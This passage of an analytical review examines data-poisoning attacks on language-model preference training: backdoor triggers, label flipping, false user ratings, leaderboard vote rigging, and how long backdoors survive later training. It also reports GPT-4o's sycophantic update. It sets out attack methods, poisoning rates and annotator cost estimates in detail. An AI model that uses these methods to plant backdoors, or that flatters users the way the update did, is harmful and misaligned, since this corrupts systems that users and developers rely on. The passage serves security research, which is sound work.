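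*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion with a different attack. A hypothetical attacker adds whole preference pairs, including the prompts and answers, to a public dataset that developers download. The attacker wants the assistant to praise or criticise a particular entity, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, and uses no trigger. Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the poisoned answers by adding mentions of the entity to existing good ones. Some pairs rank a poisoned answer above a poor answer from the original data. Others teach the reward model to give lower scores to answers that mention the entity in the tone the attacker doesn't want.

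They added 3,500 such pairs to 349,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit votes (a poisoning rate of 1%) and 2,000 to Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons (4.6%). They also used the poisoned answers in fine-tuning. Instead of PPO, they used best-of-N training, in which the assistant writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the assistant trains on those picks. They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the entity in the intended tone were rising and appeared in at least 10% of the chosen answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of entity, tone and dataset.

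In the positive attacks on the Anthropic data, at least 95% of the chosen answers mentioned the target entity favourably, and this held for all six entities. That rate may be too high for a practical attack, because an assistant that praised Coca-Cola in nearly every answer would soon be taken out of service, as Baumgärtner and colleagues more or less concede. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or below.

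The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned assistant already mentioned the entity in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its answers. This low rate can be enough because the reward model picks from 32 answers, and only one has to contain the mention. If each answer independently has a 5.3% chance of containing it, at least one will do so about 82% of the time (1 − 0.947³²). At 1%, the figure is about 28%. The reward model also generally had to rate the poisoned answer above the original good one in at least 82.8% of pairs, although one attack succeeded with 71.4%. These thresholds come from 24 runs on a single family of models, so the exact numbers may not hold for other families.

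### Flipping labels and nothing else

Many annotators can't write prompts or answers and only choose between two answers they are shown. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents RankPoison, an attack designed for someone in this position. Its modest goal is to make the model give longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token. The attacker cannot change any text but can see the whole dataset and choose which labels to flip.

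To choose which labels to flip, the attacker first finds comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, so that a flip would reward length. The attacker then keeps only those whose two answers get nearly equal scores from a clean reward model, because flipping them does little damage to safety. Finally, the attacker flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

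Wang and colleagues tried this with the original LLaMA-7B, PPO and a public safety dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. The poisoned assistant gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when they flipped suitable labels at random. Average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, but random flipping raised it to 13.7%. Carefully selecting which labels to flip therefore made the attack both stronger and harder to notice. The method also worked for making the assistant use exclamation marks.

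The backdoor version was less precise. Wang and colleagues used questions containing "How" as the trigger, because an annotator who can't edit prompts needs a trigger that already appears in them. Average answer length rose by 24% on questions with the trigger, but also by 14% on those without it. A common trigger word makes the effect hard to confine, but a rare one may not occur often enough in the data.

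Arithmetic partly explains why the choice of labels matters so much. In the earlier worked example of a reward model's loss, the honest label pulled the score gap one way with a strength of 0.31, and the flipped label pulled it the other way with a strength of 0.69. The total swing is 1 for any starting scores, because the two probabilities always add up to 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, similarly prove that in a simplified form of DPO, flipping a given label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each flip in advance and look for a set that adds up to the desired change.

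They also derive a minimum:

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β),

where ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's target. With β = 0.1 and a pull of 50, the attacker must flip at least 250 labels. The pull is a sum over the honest comparisons, so it tends to grow as the developer adds more of them. Yang and colleagues cite a related proof that an attacker who adds new pairs, instead of flipping old ones, needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset.

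An attacker may need far fewer flipped labels than a crude attack uses. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show that many different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. If a reward model judged answers by length alone, flipping one pair whose answers differ by 100 words would have the same effect as flipping ten pairs that differ by 10 words. Real reward models use thousands of features, but an attacker can exploit the same redundancy if the dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features. Kusaka and colleagues turn the search for the smallest set into a standard optimisation problem and use it to reduce the number of flips that existing attacks need.

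*SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 experimental study by Junlin Wu and others in which flipping just 0.3% of labels was also enough to manipulate a model. However, Yang and Kusaka's calculations, like RankPoison, assume an attacker who can search the whole dataset and flip any label in it. An intruder in a vendor's storage might be able to do that, but an ordinary annotator sees only his or her own tasks and can't choose which comparisons to label.

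### Poisoning direct preference optimisation

In DPO, the assistant learns directly from the labels. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that whether this makes poisoning easier depends on the attacker's knowledge. They repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack on the same Anthropic data, using DPO on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. When they chose at random which comparisons to poison, they had to poison 4–5% of the comparisons, about the same as with PPO.

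They reduced the poisoned share to 0.5% by choosing which comparisons to poison. They first trained a model on clean data, then found the pairs in which that model most strongly favoured the chosen answer and flipped their labels. On Llama 2, after five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% of the data poisoned this way. Random poisoning needed 4% to reach 3.43. On their other measure, a clean reward model's scores, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data did somewhat less damage than poisoning 4% at random, so "similar" slightly overstates the result.

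To make this choice, the attacker needs the dataset and a clean model much like the developer's. The most useful comparisons for attacking Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, so studying one might help an attacker somewhat against the other. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make the model harmful in general, without any trigger. This required poisoning about 25% of the data, even with chosen comparisons, presumably because honest labels on similar prompts counteracted the false ones.

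Sanderson and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on their smallest model by poisoning a random 2% of the DPO data and leaving the fine-tuning data clean. When they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, 1% of the DPO data was enough. They describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the two stages. The split also uses fewer poisoned examples, since it takes about 22 refusals and 425 comparisons, whereas putting the full 1.5% into DPO takes roughly 640 comparisons.

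The effect of poisoned labels varies widely between models. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. One attack poisoned 3% of the preference data so that the assistant would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a short trigger sentence appeared at the end of the prompt. Averaged over the four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. A second attack, with 5% poisoned data, made triggered answers much less helpful but barely affected their honesty.

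Much of this variation comes from the trigger. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla about 6% more often when the trigger was the ordinary sentence and 97% more often when it was an odd codeword. Unusual triggers are easier for a model to learn, but also easier for a reviewer to spot.

Fu and colleagues also fitted an equation to the relation between poisoning rate and mentions. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b it is

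log f = 143.37 · r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r the poisoned fraction of the data. They take it as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The equation suggests nearly the reverse. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so the growth is steep once there is a fair amount of poison, but a rate of 0.1% would raise mentions only from about 6 in 10,000 answers to 7.

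A trigger can be more general than a fixed string. In another test, Fu and colleagues labelled each prompt with a year and poisoned only those marked 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for those years, and to 28 for 2026, which never appeared in training. *GREAT* (2025) uses emotional language as the trigger and reports that the backdoor responds to wordings absent from the poisoned data. Users could set off such a backdoor without knowing about it.

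Even DPO can leave a gap between what a model prefers and what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned pairs favour answers that speak badly of AI whenever the subject comes up. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts for the open model Pythia and 7% for a Qwen model. The models had learned the preference better than these figures suggest, but it only partly affected the answers they wrote. DPO changes the relative probability of the two answers in each pair, and the model may still write a different answer.

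Training without preference labels doesn't remove the risk of poisoning. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a jailbreak backdoor in a model during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses no reward model.

### What the different rates mean

The studies measure success in different ways, so their rates give only a rough ranking.

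| Study | What the attacker can do | Goal | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Write prompts with a trigger and label the answers | Harmful answers on any subject | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the assistant | Backdoor in both model sizes, with fine-tuning data also poisoned |
| Wang and colleagues | See the whole dataset and flip labels | Longer answers | 5% | Longer than the clean model's in 73% of cases |
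| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add whole preference pairs to public data | Praise or criticism of an entity | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Add triggers and flip labels, with a clean model to study for the lowest rate | Harmful answers after DPO | 0.5% if chosen, 4–5% if random | Similar harm at both rates by one measure |
| Fu and colleagues | Add triggers, rewrite answers or swap labels | Mentions of an entity, or worse answers, after DPO | 3% or 5% | From almost no effect to 82 points |
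| Sanderson and colleagues | Add triggers and flip labels, in some tests with poisoned fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 2% for DPO, 5% for PPO | DPO attack works alone; PPO attack needs poisoned fine-tuning |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Supply preference pairs | Hostility to AI after DPO | 10% | 30% success on Pythia, 7% on Qwen |

Neither of the often-quoted 0.5% figures describes an ordinary annotator corrupting an assistant. Rando and Tramèr's figure covers only the reward model, and Pathmanathan and colleagues' assumes an attacker who knows the entire dataset. The experiments suggest that an annotator who labels whatever comes up would need to poison a few percent of the preference data, and perhaps some of the fine-tuning data too.

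All of this work also poisons a finished dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) calls training on such a dataset offline, and the attacks it lists target this kind of training. In online training, annotators judge the model's new answers as it learns. Rando and Tramèr caution that their attack might behave differently if annotators were labelling the answers of the model under attack. It might even become easier, since the attacker could see which prompts that model was close to answering.

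### How long one annotator would need

Pathmanathan and colleagues count 42,537 comparisons in Anthropic's harmlessness data. A dishonest annotator who completed one comparison every eight minutes would label 60 in an eight-hour day.

- For 0.5% of the set, the annotator needs about 212 false comparisons, or four working days.
- For 5%, the annotator needs about 2,130, or about 35 working days.

By this estimate, one person could supply enough false labels in only seven weeks on the job to plant a backdoor in a dataset that researchers have used for years. The estimate rests on several assumptions, and most of them favour the attacker.

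The attack depends most on having only one annotator judge each item. In Anthropic's dataset, the same person wrote the prompt and was the only one to rank the answers, and OpenAI mostly used one annotator per item for InstructGPT. If other people ranked the answers to the attacker's prompts, they would mark the safe answer as better even with the trigger present. The attacker would then lose those poisoned labels, and the honest labels would also teach the reward model to ignore the trigger.

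The calculation also assumes that every comparison the annotator submits is false and that the developer keeps them all, even though one account would be submitting more than 2,000 harmful prompts ending in the same strange word. If only one in five of the annotator's comparisons were false, the annotator would need about 177 days to poison 5% of the dataset, and would by then have labelled a quarter of it.

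The figure of 60 a day is a guess, and someone who managed 200 could finish in 11 days. The size of the dataset matters more. At 60 a day, 5% of the 330,000 comparisons in Wang and colleagues' experiment would take one person 275 working days, and 5% of a million would take more than three years. The time grows with the dataset only if the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which is not certain for large models.

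For a given team, it may be simpler to count the people needed to poison the labels than the days. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so each supplied 2.5% of the labels on average, and two could have poisoned 5%. On a project with 400 equally busy annotators, poisoning 5% would take 20 people, or one person with 20 accounts.

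## Poisoning through the ratings of ordinary users

To work as an annotator, a saboteur has to pass a vendor's checks or rent an account from someone who has. But anyone who signs up for a chat assistant can rate its answers, and the company knows little about who these users are or why they chose a rating. Users do have less control over the data than annotators, some of whom write or edit answers themselves. A user writes only the prompt and then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, so to teach the assistant a falsehood this way, the user must first get the assistant to state it.

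### Which companies train on chats and ratings

Most large developers train on the chats of people with personal accounts unless the user turns this off. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studied the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to do this. Training on chats was still the default at most major chatbots in September 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*). Anthropic trained only on the chats of Claude users who had opted in until new terms changed this on 25 September 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

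Providers often apply looser rules to rated conversations than to other chats. The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Assistant (personal accounts) | Ordinary chats | Rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
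| Claude | Anthropic may train on them if the user's settings allow it | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Gemini | Google may train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Google may use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |

Microsoft lets people with personal Copilot accounts opt out of training, and under xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum*, European users of its assistant Grok can object to training in their settings. Business accounts are usually better protected from having their data used this way. OpenAI does not train on their data by default, but Anthropic may train on a commercial customer's conversation if someone at the company rates it.

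The companies' disclosures about filtering mostly concern privacy. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive material. A false claim about a share price contains nothing private, so these tools would presumably let it through. At Google, specially trained teams review feedback on Gemini, and a reviewer might notice a strange prompt. None of these companies describes a test for dishonest or coordinated ratings. They may well have one without disclosing it, since publishing the details would help attackers avoid it.

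Protecting users' privacy can also make an attack harder to trace. Anthropic separates each rating from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with that user's other conversations. Unless Anthropic checks for abuse before this step, it would struggle to tell whether 200 similar ratings came from one account or from 200 different people.

### An attack using only prompts and ratings

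*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker with an ordinary user account could teach a model. The attacker cannot see or edit the training data. The developer periodically retrains the model on rated conversations, most of them from honest users.

The attacker chooses a falsehood, writes a prompt that makes the model pick at random between it and a truthful answer, and upvotes the falsehood when it appears. In a second version, the prompt also contains the question the attacker wants the model to answer falsely in future, such as what a certain animal is. The aim is to tie the falsehood to the question, so that the model repeats it when somebody asks the question normally.

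The attacker needs the model to give the false answer some of the time, but not always. If the model never gives it, there is nothing to upvote. If the model is already certain to give it in reply to that prompt, an upvote has nothing to change. A simplified calculation with only two possible answers shows why an even chance is best. Let p be the probability of the false answer. The attacker sees it in a fraction p of attempts, and each upvote then pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The average effect per prompt is therefore proportional to

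p · (1 − p),

which is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

It was easy to get the false answer close to half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave it in 43% of trials and Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, an older open-weight model, gave it in 68%, sometimes with extra text around it. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that the prompts work on a strong commercial model. They did the training on the two 7-billion-parameter models, and their main results are for Zephyr.

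They trained mostly with a method called KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs of answers. Its loss for one rated answer is

loss = 1 − σ( f · β · [r − z] ),

where f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. As in DPO, r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted. Lowering the loss makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

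The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for the ratings of honest users. Hillel and colleagues then tested the model without the attacker's special prompt. They had it choose between a true and a false statement, and they also asked it open questions. GPT-4o judged the open answers.

| The ordinary user's aim | Forced choice | Open questions |
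|---|---|---|
| Make the model believe in an invented animal | False answer rose from 5% to 51%, or 65% with the question in the prompt | No lasting effect at this scale |
| Spread false financial news | False answer rose from 34% to 80.7% | No lasting effect at this scale |
| Make the model write insecure code | Insecure version chosen in 53% of cases | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The false news included an invented crash in the US stock market. The insecure code switched off the check that a program is connected to the genuine server, which could let someone intercept its traffic. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the insecure one half the time, so 53% is only slightly above chance. The 60% in open questions is more worrying because people normally ask an assistant to write code rather than choose between two finished versions.

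Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier to poison because the model already knew the insecure pattern and only had to start preferring it, whereas an invented animal required it to learn something that contradicted what it knew. They tried training sets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned, and the model still went back to its original answers when they asked openly about the animal or the news. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time in a preliminary test.

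Poisoning worked much better when the attacker had direct access to the training data. Hillel and colleagues put the ordinary question and the false answer into the training set, as an intruder at a vendor might, and kept the poisoned share at 10%. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of forced choices and gave it in 93% of open answers. An ordinary user's poisoned examples also contain the unusual prompt, and the model seems to learn the falsehood largely as a reply to that prompt. This link to the prompt is probably a developer's main protection against poisoning through user ratings.

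The model's general ability barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning. On TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many academic subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the direct attack and 62.9% after it. In the user's attacks, scores stayed around 60% with the invented animal and rose about two points with the false news.

The attack was weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those with KTO, but they report only 11% for forced choices and 5% for open questions. It is unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or an increase over the original model. Either way, it is far below the 51% and 65% they got with KTO.

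### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI found out by accident that user ratings can help make a commercial assistant sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after which the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

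The company realised by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The ratings were one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI did not say publicly how much each contributed.

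A modest change in the weight given to users' ratings could turn a harmless bias into the model's usual behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.8. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the balanced answer wins by 0.1 (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8). If they count 0.7 times as much, the flattering answer wins by 0.06. These numbers are hypothetical, as OpenAI has not published its real weights.

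This didn't require dishonest ratings, since the users presumably liked the answers they upvoted. User preferences also affected the testing, because OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and measured their reactions partly by the same kind of rating. Those results looked good, as did most of the automated tests, but none of the automated tests used before a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

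OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials looked good. It promised to take its expert testers more seriously and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not say it would stop training on users' ratings, and its current terms still allow that training.

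These changes should help catch another broad shift in personality, but they would do less against a deliberate attack on a narrow subject. Staff noticed the flattery within two days because it appeared across ordinary conversations, whereas a false claim about one company's shares would appear only when somebody asked about that company.

### Votes on public leaderboards

People also rate assistants on websites that the developers do not run. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena combines the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula and publishes a ranking.

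A false vote can poison a model only if a developer trains on it, and Arena gives developers data they could train on. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, offered early access to data to companies "who wish to improve their models". Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models, to help them improve their models. The policy does not specify whether each conversation comes with its vote.

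Developers have a good reason to use this material. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data. In their own experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that such training pays off on Arena's kind of question, but not that any particular company has done it. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

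Votes can also influence a product without entering its training data. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a developer releases the version that scores best, the voters have helped choose the model that all users receive.

In a simulation built from about 1.7 million real votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still help the favoured one, for example by lowering the score of the model just above it. The attacker uses a classifier to guess which models wrote the unnamed answers, then casts whichever vote helps most. If the attacker voted only when the favoured model appeared, gaining a single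 place could take more than 10,000 votes, because any one model appears in only about 1% of comparisons.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from a simulation that manipulating Arena's leaderboard would take about a thousand votes. It also describes work with Arena's developers on defences, including logins and bot checks. The best evidence from the live site comes from an older paper, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), which reports that 100 automated queries sent on 13 October 2024 got past the bot checks then in place.

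But a ranking is much easier to disturb than a model's behaviour. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing just 0.003% of the votes changed the order of the top models, whose scores can be very close. To change what a model says about a subject, an attacker needs many examples on that subject and a developer who trains on them. The few hundred votes in Min and colleagues' simulation are therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to poison a model through Arena.

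### Whether honest ratings drown out false ones

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a few hundred false ratings are unlikely to matter when many honest people rate answers to the same question. If 10,000 honest users rate answers about a common medicine, 200 saboteurs supply only about 2% of the ratings.

But an attacker can choose a subject that hardly anyone else asks about. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of false financial news with 10,000 clean ones, and the model still chose the false news in 73% of forced choices, compared with 34% before training. They suggest that the clean examples had little effect because most were about other subjects. This suggests that the number of false ratings matters more than their share, at least in small training sets. However, forced choice was the easier test for the attack to pass, and the model did not repeat the false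 news when asked open questions, even after training on far more poisoned examples.

Honest ratings may also protect a developer by making false ones unlikely to get into the training set at all. Suppose a company collects 100 million ratings and trains on a random one in a thousand. If an attacker submits 300 false ratings, on average 0.3 of them will be in the training set. To get 100 in, the attacker would have to submit about 100,000.

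Given how often GPT-5 and Qwen gave the false answer, an attacker would need roughly 440 prompts to give it 200 upvotes, which would take a little over seven hours at one prompt a minute. Giving it 100,000 upvotes would take more than 220,000 prompts, and therefore automation and probably many accounts. That much activity is far easier to notice.

Developers are unlikely to select conversations at random. A developer looking for unusual questions might pick more of the attacker's conversations, while one that removes near-identical prompts would discard most of them. Removing only exact copies would not be enough, because Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of differently worded prompts worked at least as well as a single wording. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not state in their terms what share of ratings they train on, so an outsider cannot calculate the attacker's real chances.

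A commercial developer also has defences that the experiment lacked. OpenAI combines user ratings with signals for whether an answer is correct and safe, and these should count against any false claim that the grader detects. The grader might miss false claims about recent events or obscure products.

The objection also assumes that honest ratings push the model in the right direction. The GPT-4o update suggests that they sometimes don't, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised the model's jailbroken answers. People can rate only what they notice. A programmer who asks for a script may upvote one that runs without errors, even if it runs because the assistant switched off a security check. Honest users could therefore reinforce the attacker's work. In Hillel and colleagues' main experiments, insecure code was the only falsehood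 to carry over to open questions.

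## Whether poisoned feedback could compromise a commercial assistant

Researchers have planted backdoors in open models with false preference labels, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The argument that someone could do so has five premises:

1. An attacker can supply feedback to the developer.
2. Enough of it enters training to change the model.
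3. The change survives later training.
4. Nobody notices before release.
5. The attacker gains something that cheaper attacks don't give.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 3% chance of holding (0.5⁵). These numbers are invented, and 3% would be quite high if many people tried to poison the feedback.

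There is good evidence that attackers can supply feedback, since people already trade annotator accounts. The attack could also plausibly go unnoticed, because backdoored models usually pass ordinary tests, although a developer can search for backdoors directly. The other three premises are more doubtful.

### How many false labels are enough

Most experiments on preference labels report the share of the data that the attacker controls. If an attack's success depends on that share, poisoning gets harder as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

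Researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through this text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but at none with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

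The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what annotators do. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

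However, the clean data they varied consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of honest refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison, but not what happens when honest refusals greatly outnumber poisoned answers.

The main experiments also planted a fairly harmless behaviour during pretraining. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safety training. The study did not test preference labels either. A label indicates only that one answer is better than another, whereas a poisoned document gives the model about 1,700 tokens to imitate.

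Rando and Tramèr used a single dataset, so their results are consistent with the attack depending on either the number of false comparisons or their share of the data. In a dataset of a million comparisons, the same attack would need about 2,100 false ones if the number matters, but 50,000 if the share does.

#### What the theory proves

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a chosen policy. They analysed a simplified RLHF in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. For single answers, they prove that some attack succeeds with no more than about

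(λ‖w‖² + 2N‖w‖) / 0.28

false comparisons. Here N is the number of honest comparisons, ‖w‖ is the size of the reward weights that would produce the target policy, and λ sets how strongly training keeps those weights small. If ‖w‖ is 1 and N is large, this comes to about seven false comparisons for every honest one.

Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker's task grows in proportion to the dataset. But the formula is an upper limit that allows for the worst case, in which every honest comparison counteracts the attack as much as possible. An attacker planting a backdoor probably faces much less resistance, since honest comparisons without the trigger provide little information about how the model should behave when the trigger appears.

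For DPO, Nika and colleagues also derive a minimum. Leaving out the attacker's margin for error, it is roughly

λd² / 0.28 − N,

where d is the distance between the parameters of the starting model and those of the target. The honest comparisons are subtracted, so the guarantee gets weaker as the dataset grows. With λ = 1 and d = 10, the minimum is about 360 − N, which says nothing once there are 360 honest comparisons. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous in this way. So the theory doesn't prove that a large dataset protects a developer. It also concerns an attacker with full knowledge who wants to dictate the model's entire policy, which is much more than a backdoor requires.

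For flipped labels, Yang and colleagues give a condition that rules out every attack with K flips or fewer:

G² > B² · [K + μK(K − 1)].

G is how strongly the honest data pulls away from the attacker's target, B is the strongest effect of any single flip, and μ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the two most similar flips push in the same direction. Suppose G is 50 and B is 0.2. If μ is 0, no attack with fewer than 62,500 flips can succeed. If μ is 0.1, the guarantee covers only attacks with fewer than about 790 flips, and if μ is 1, it covers only those with fewer than 250.

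Large preference datasets nearly always contain some very similar comparisons, so μ is likely to be high and the guarantee weak. Yang and colleagues tested their attack methods on sets of 50 and 401 real comparisons, after making sure that a successful attack existed. The tests show that the methods can find such an attack, but not how often one exists.

An attacker who wants a narrow, triggered behaviour may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, regardless of the dataset's size. The poisoned share of the data matters more for an attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour everywhere, because honest labels then directly contradict the false ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of their data to do that.

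### What later training removes

Developers usually continue training a model after using a batch of feedback, and the later training can weaken a backdoor they don't know about. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on programming agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor that made the agent send out a file of credentials, then fine-tuned the agent on benign programming tasks.

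Before this training, the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. Afterwards it worked in 8 cases for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20 for one with 7 billion and 7 for one with 30 billion. After further reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the figures were 7, 20 and 8. This lack of change makes sense because an agent that never meets the trigger in training never shows the bad behaviour, so there is nothing to penalise.

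Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a strengthened backdoor still worked in 74 cases after the same fine-tuning. But their attacker supplied the whole model, and so had far more control than an annotator does.

A backdoor from pretraining can survive when every later training stage is clean. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then turned the models trained on it into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once.

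| Stage, 4-billion-parameter model | Trigger that occurs naturally in the target's file paths | Artificial trigger in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| After DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A rate of 92.7% is possible even if the command appears in only about 8% of individual attempts. That may still be enough for an attacker, since a busy agent will encounter the trigger many times. If the trigger is natural, the attacker doesn't have to deliver it.

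Smaller models were less affected. With the natural trigger, the final rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the artificial trigger, Hu and colleagues measured a final rate of 1.4% for the largest model.

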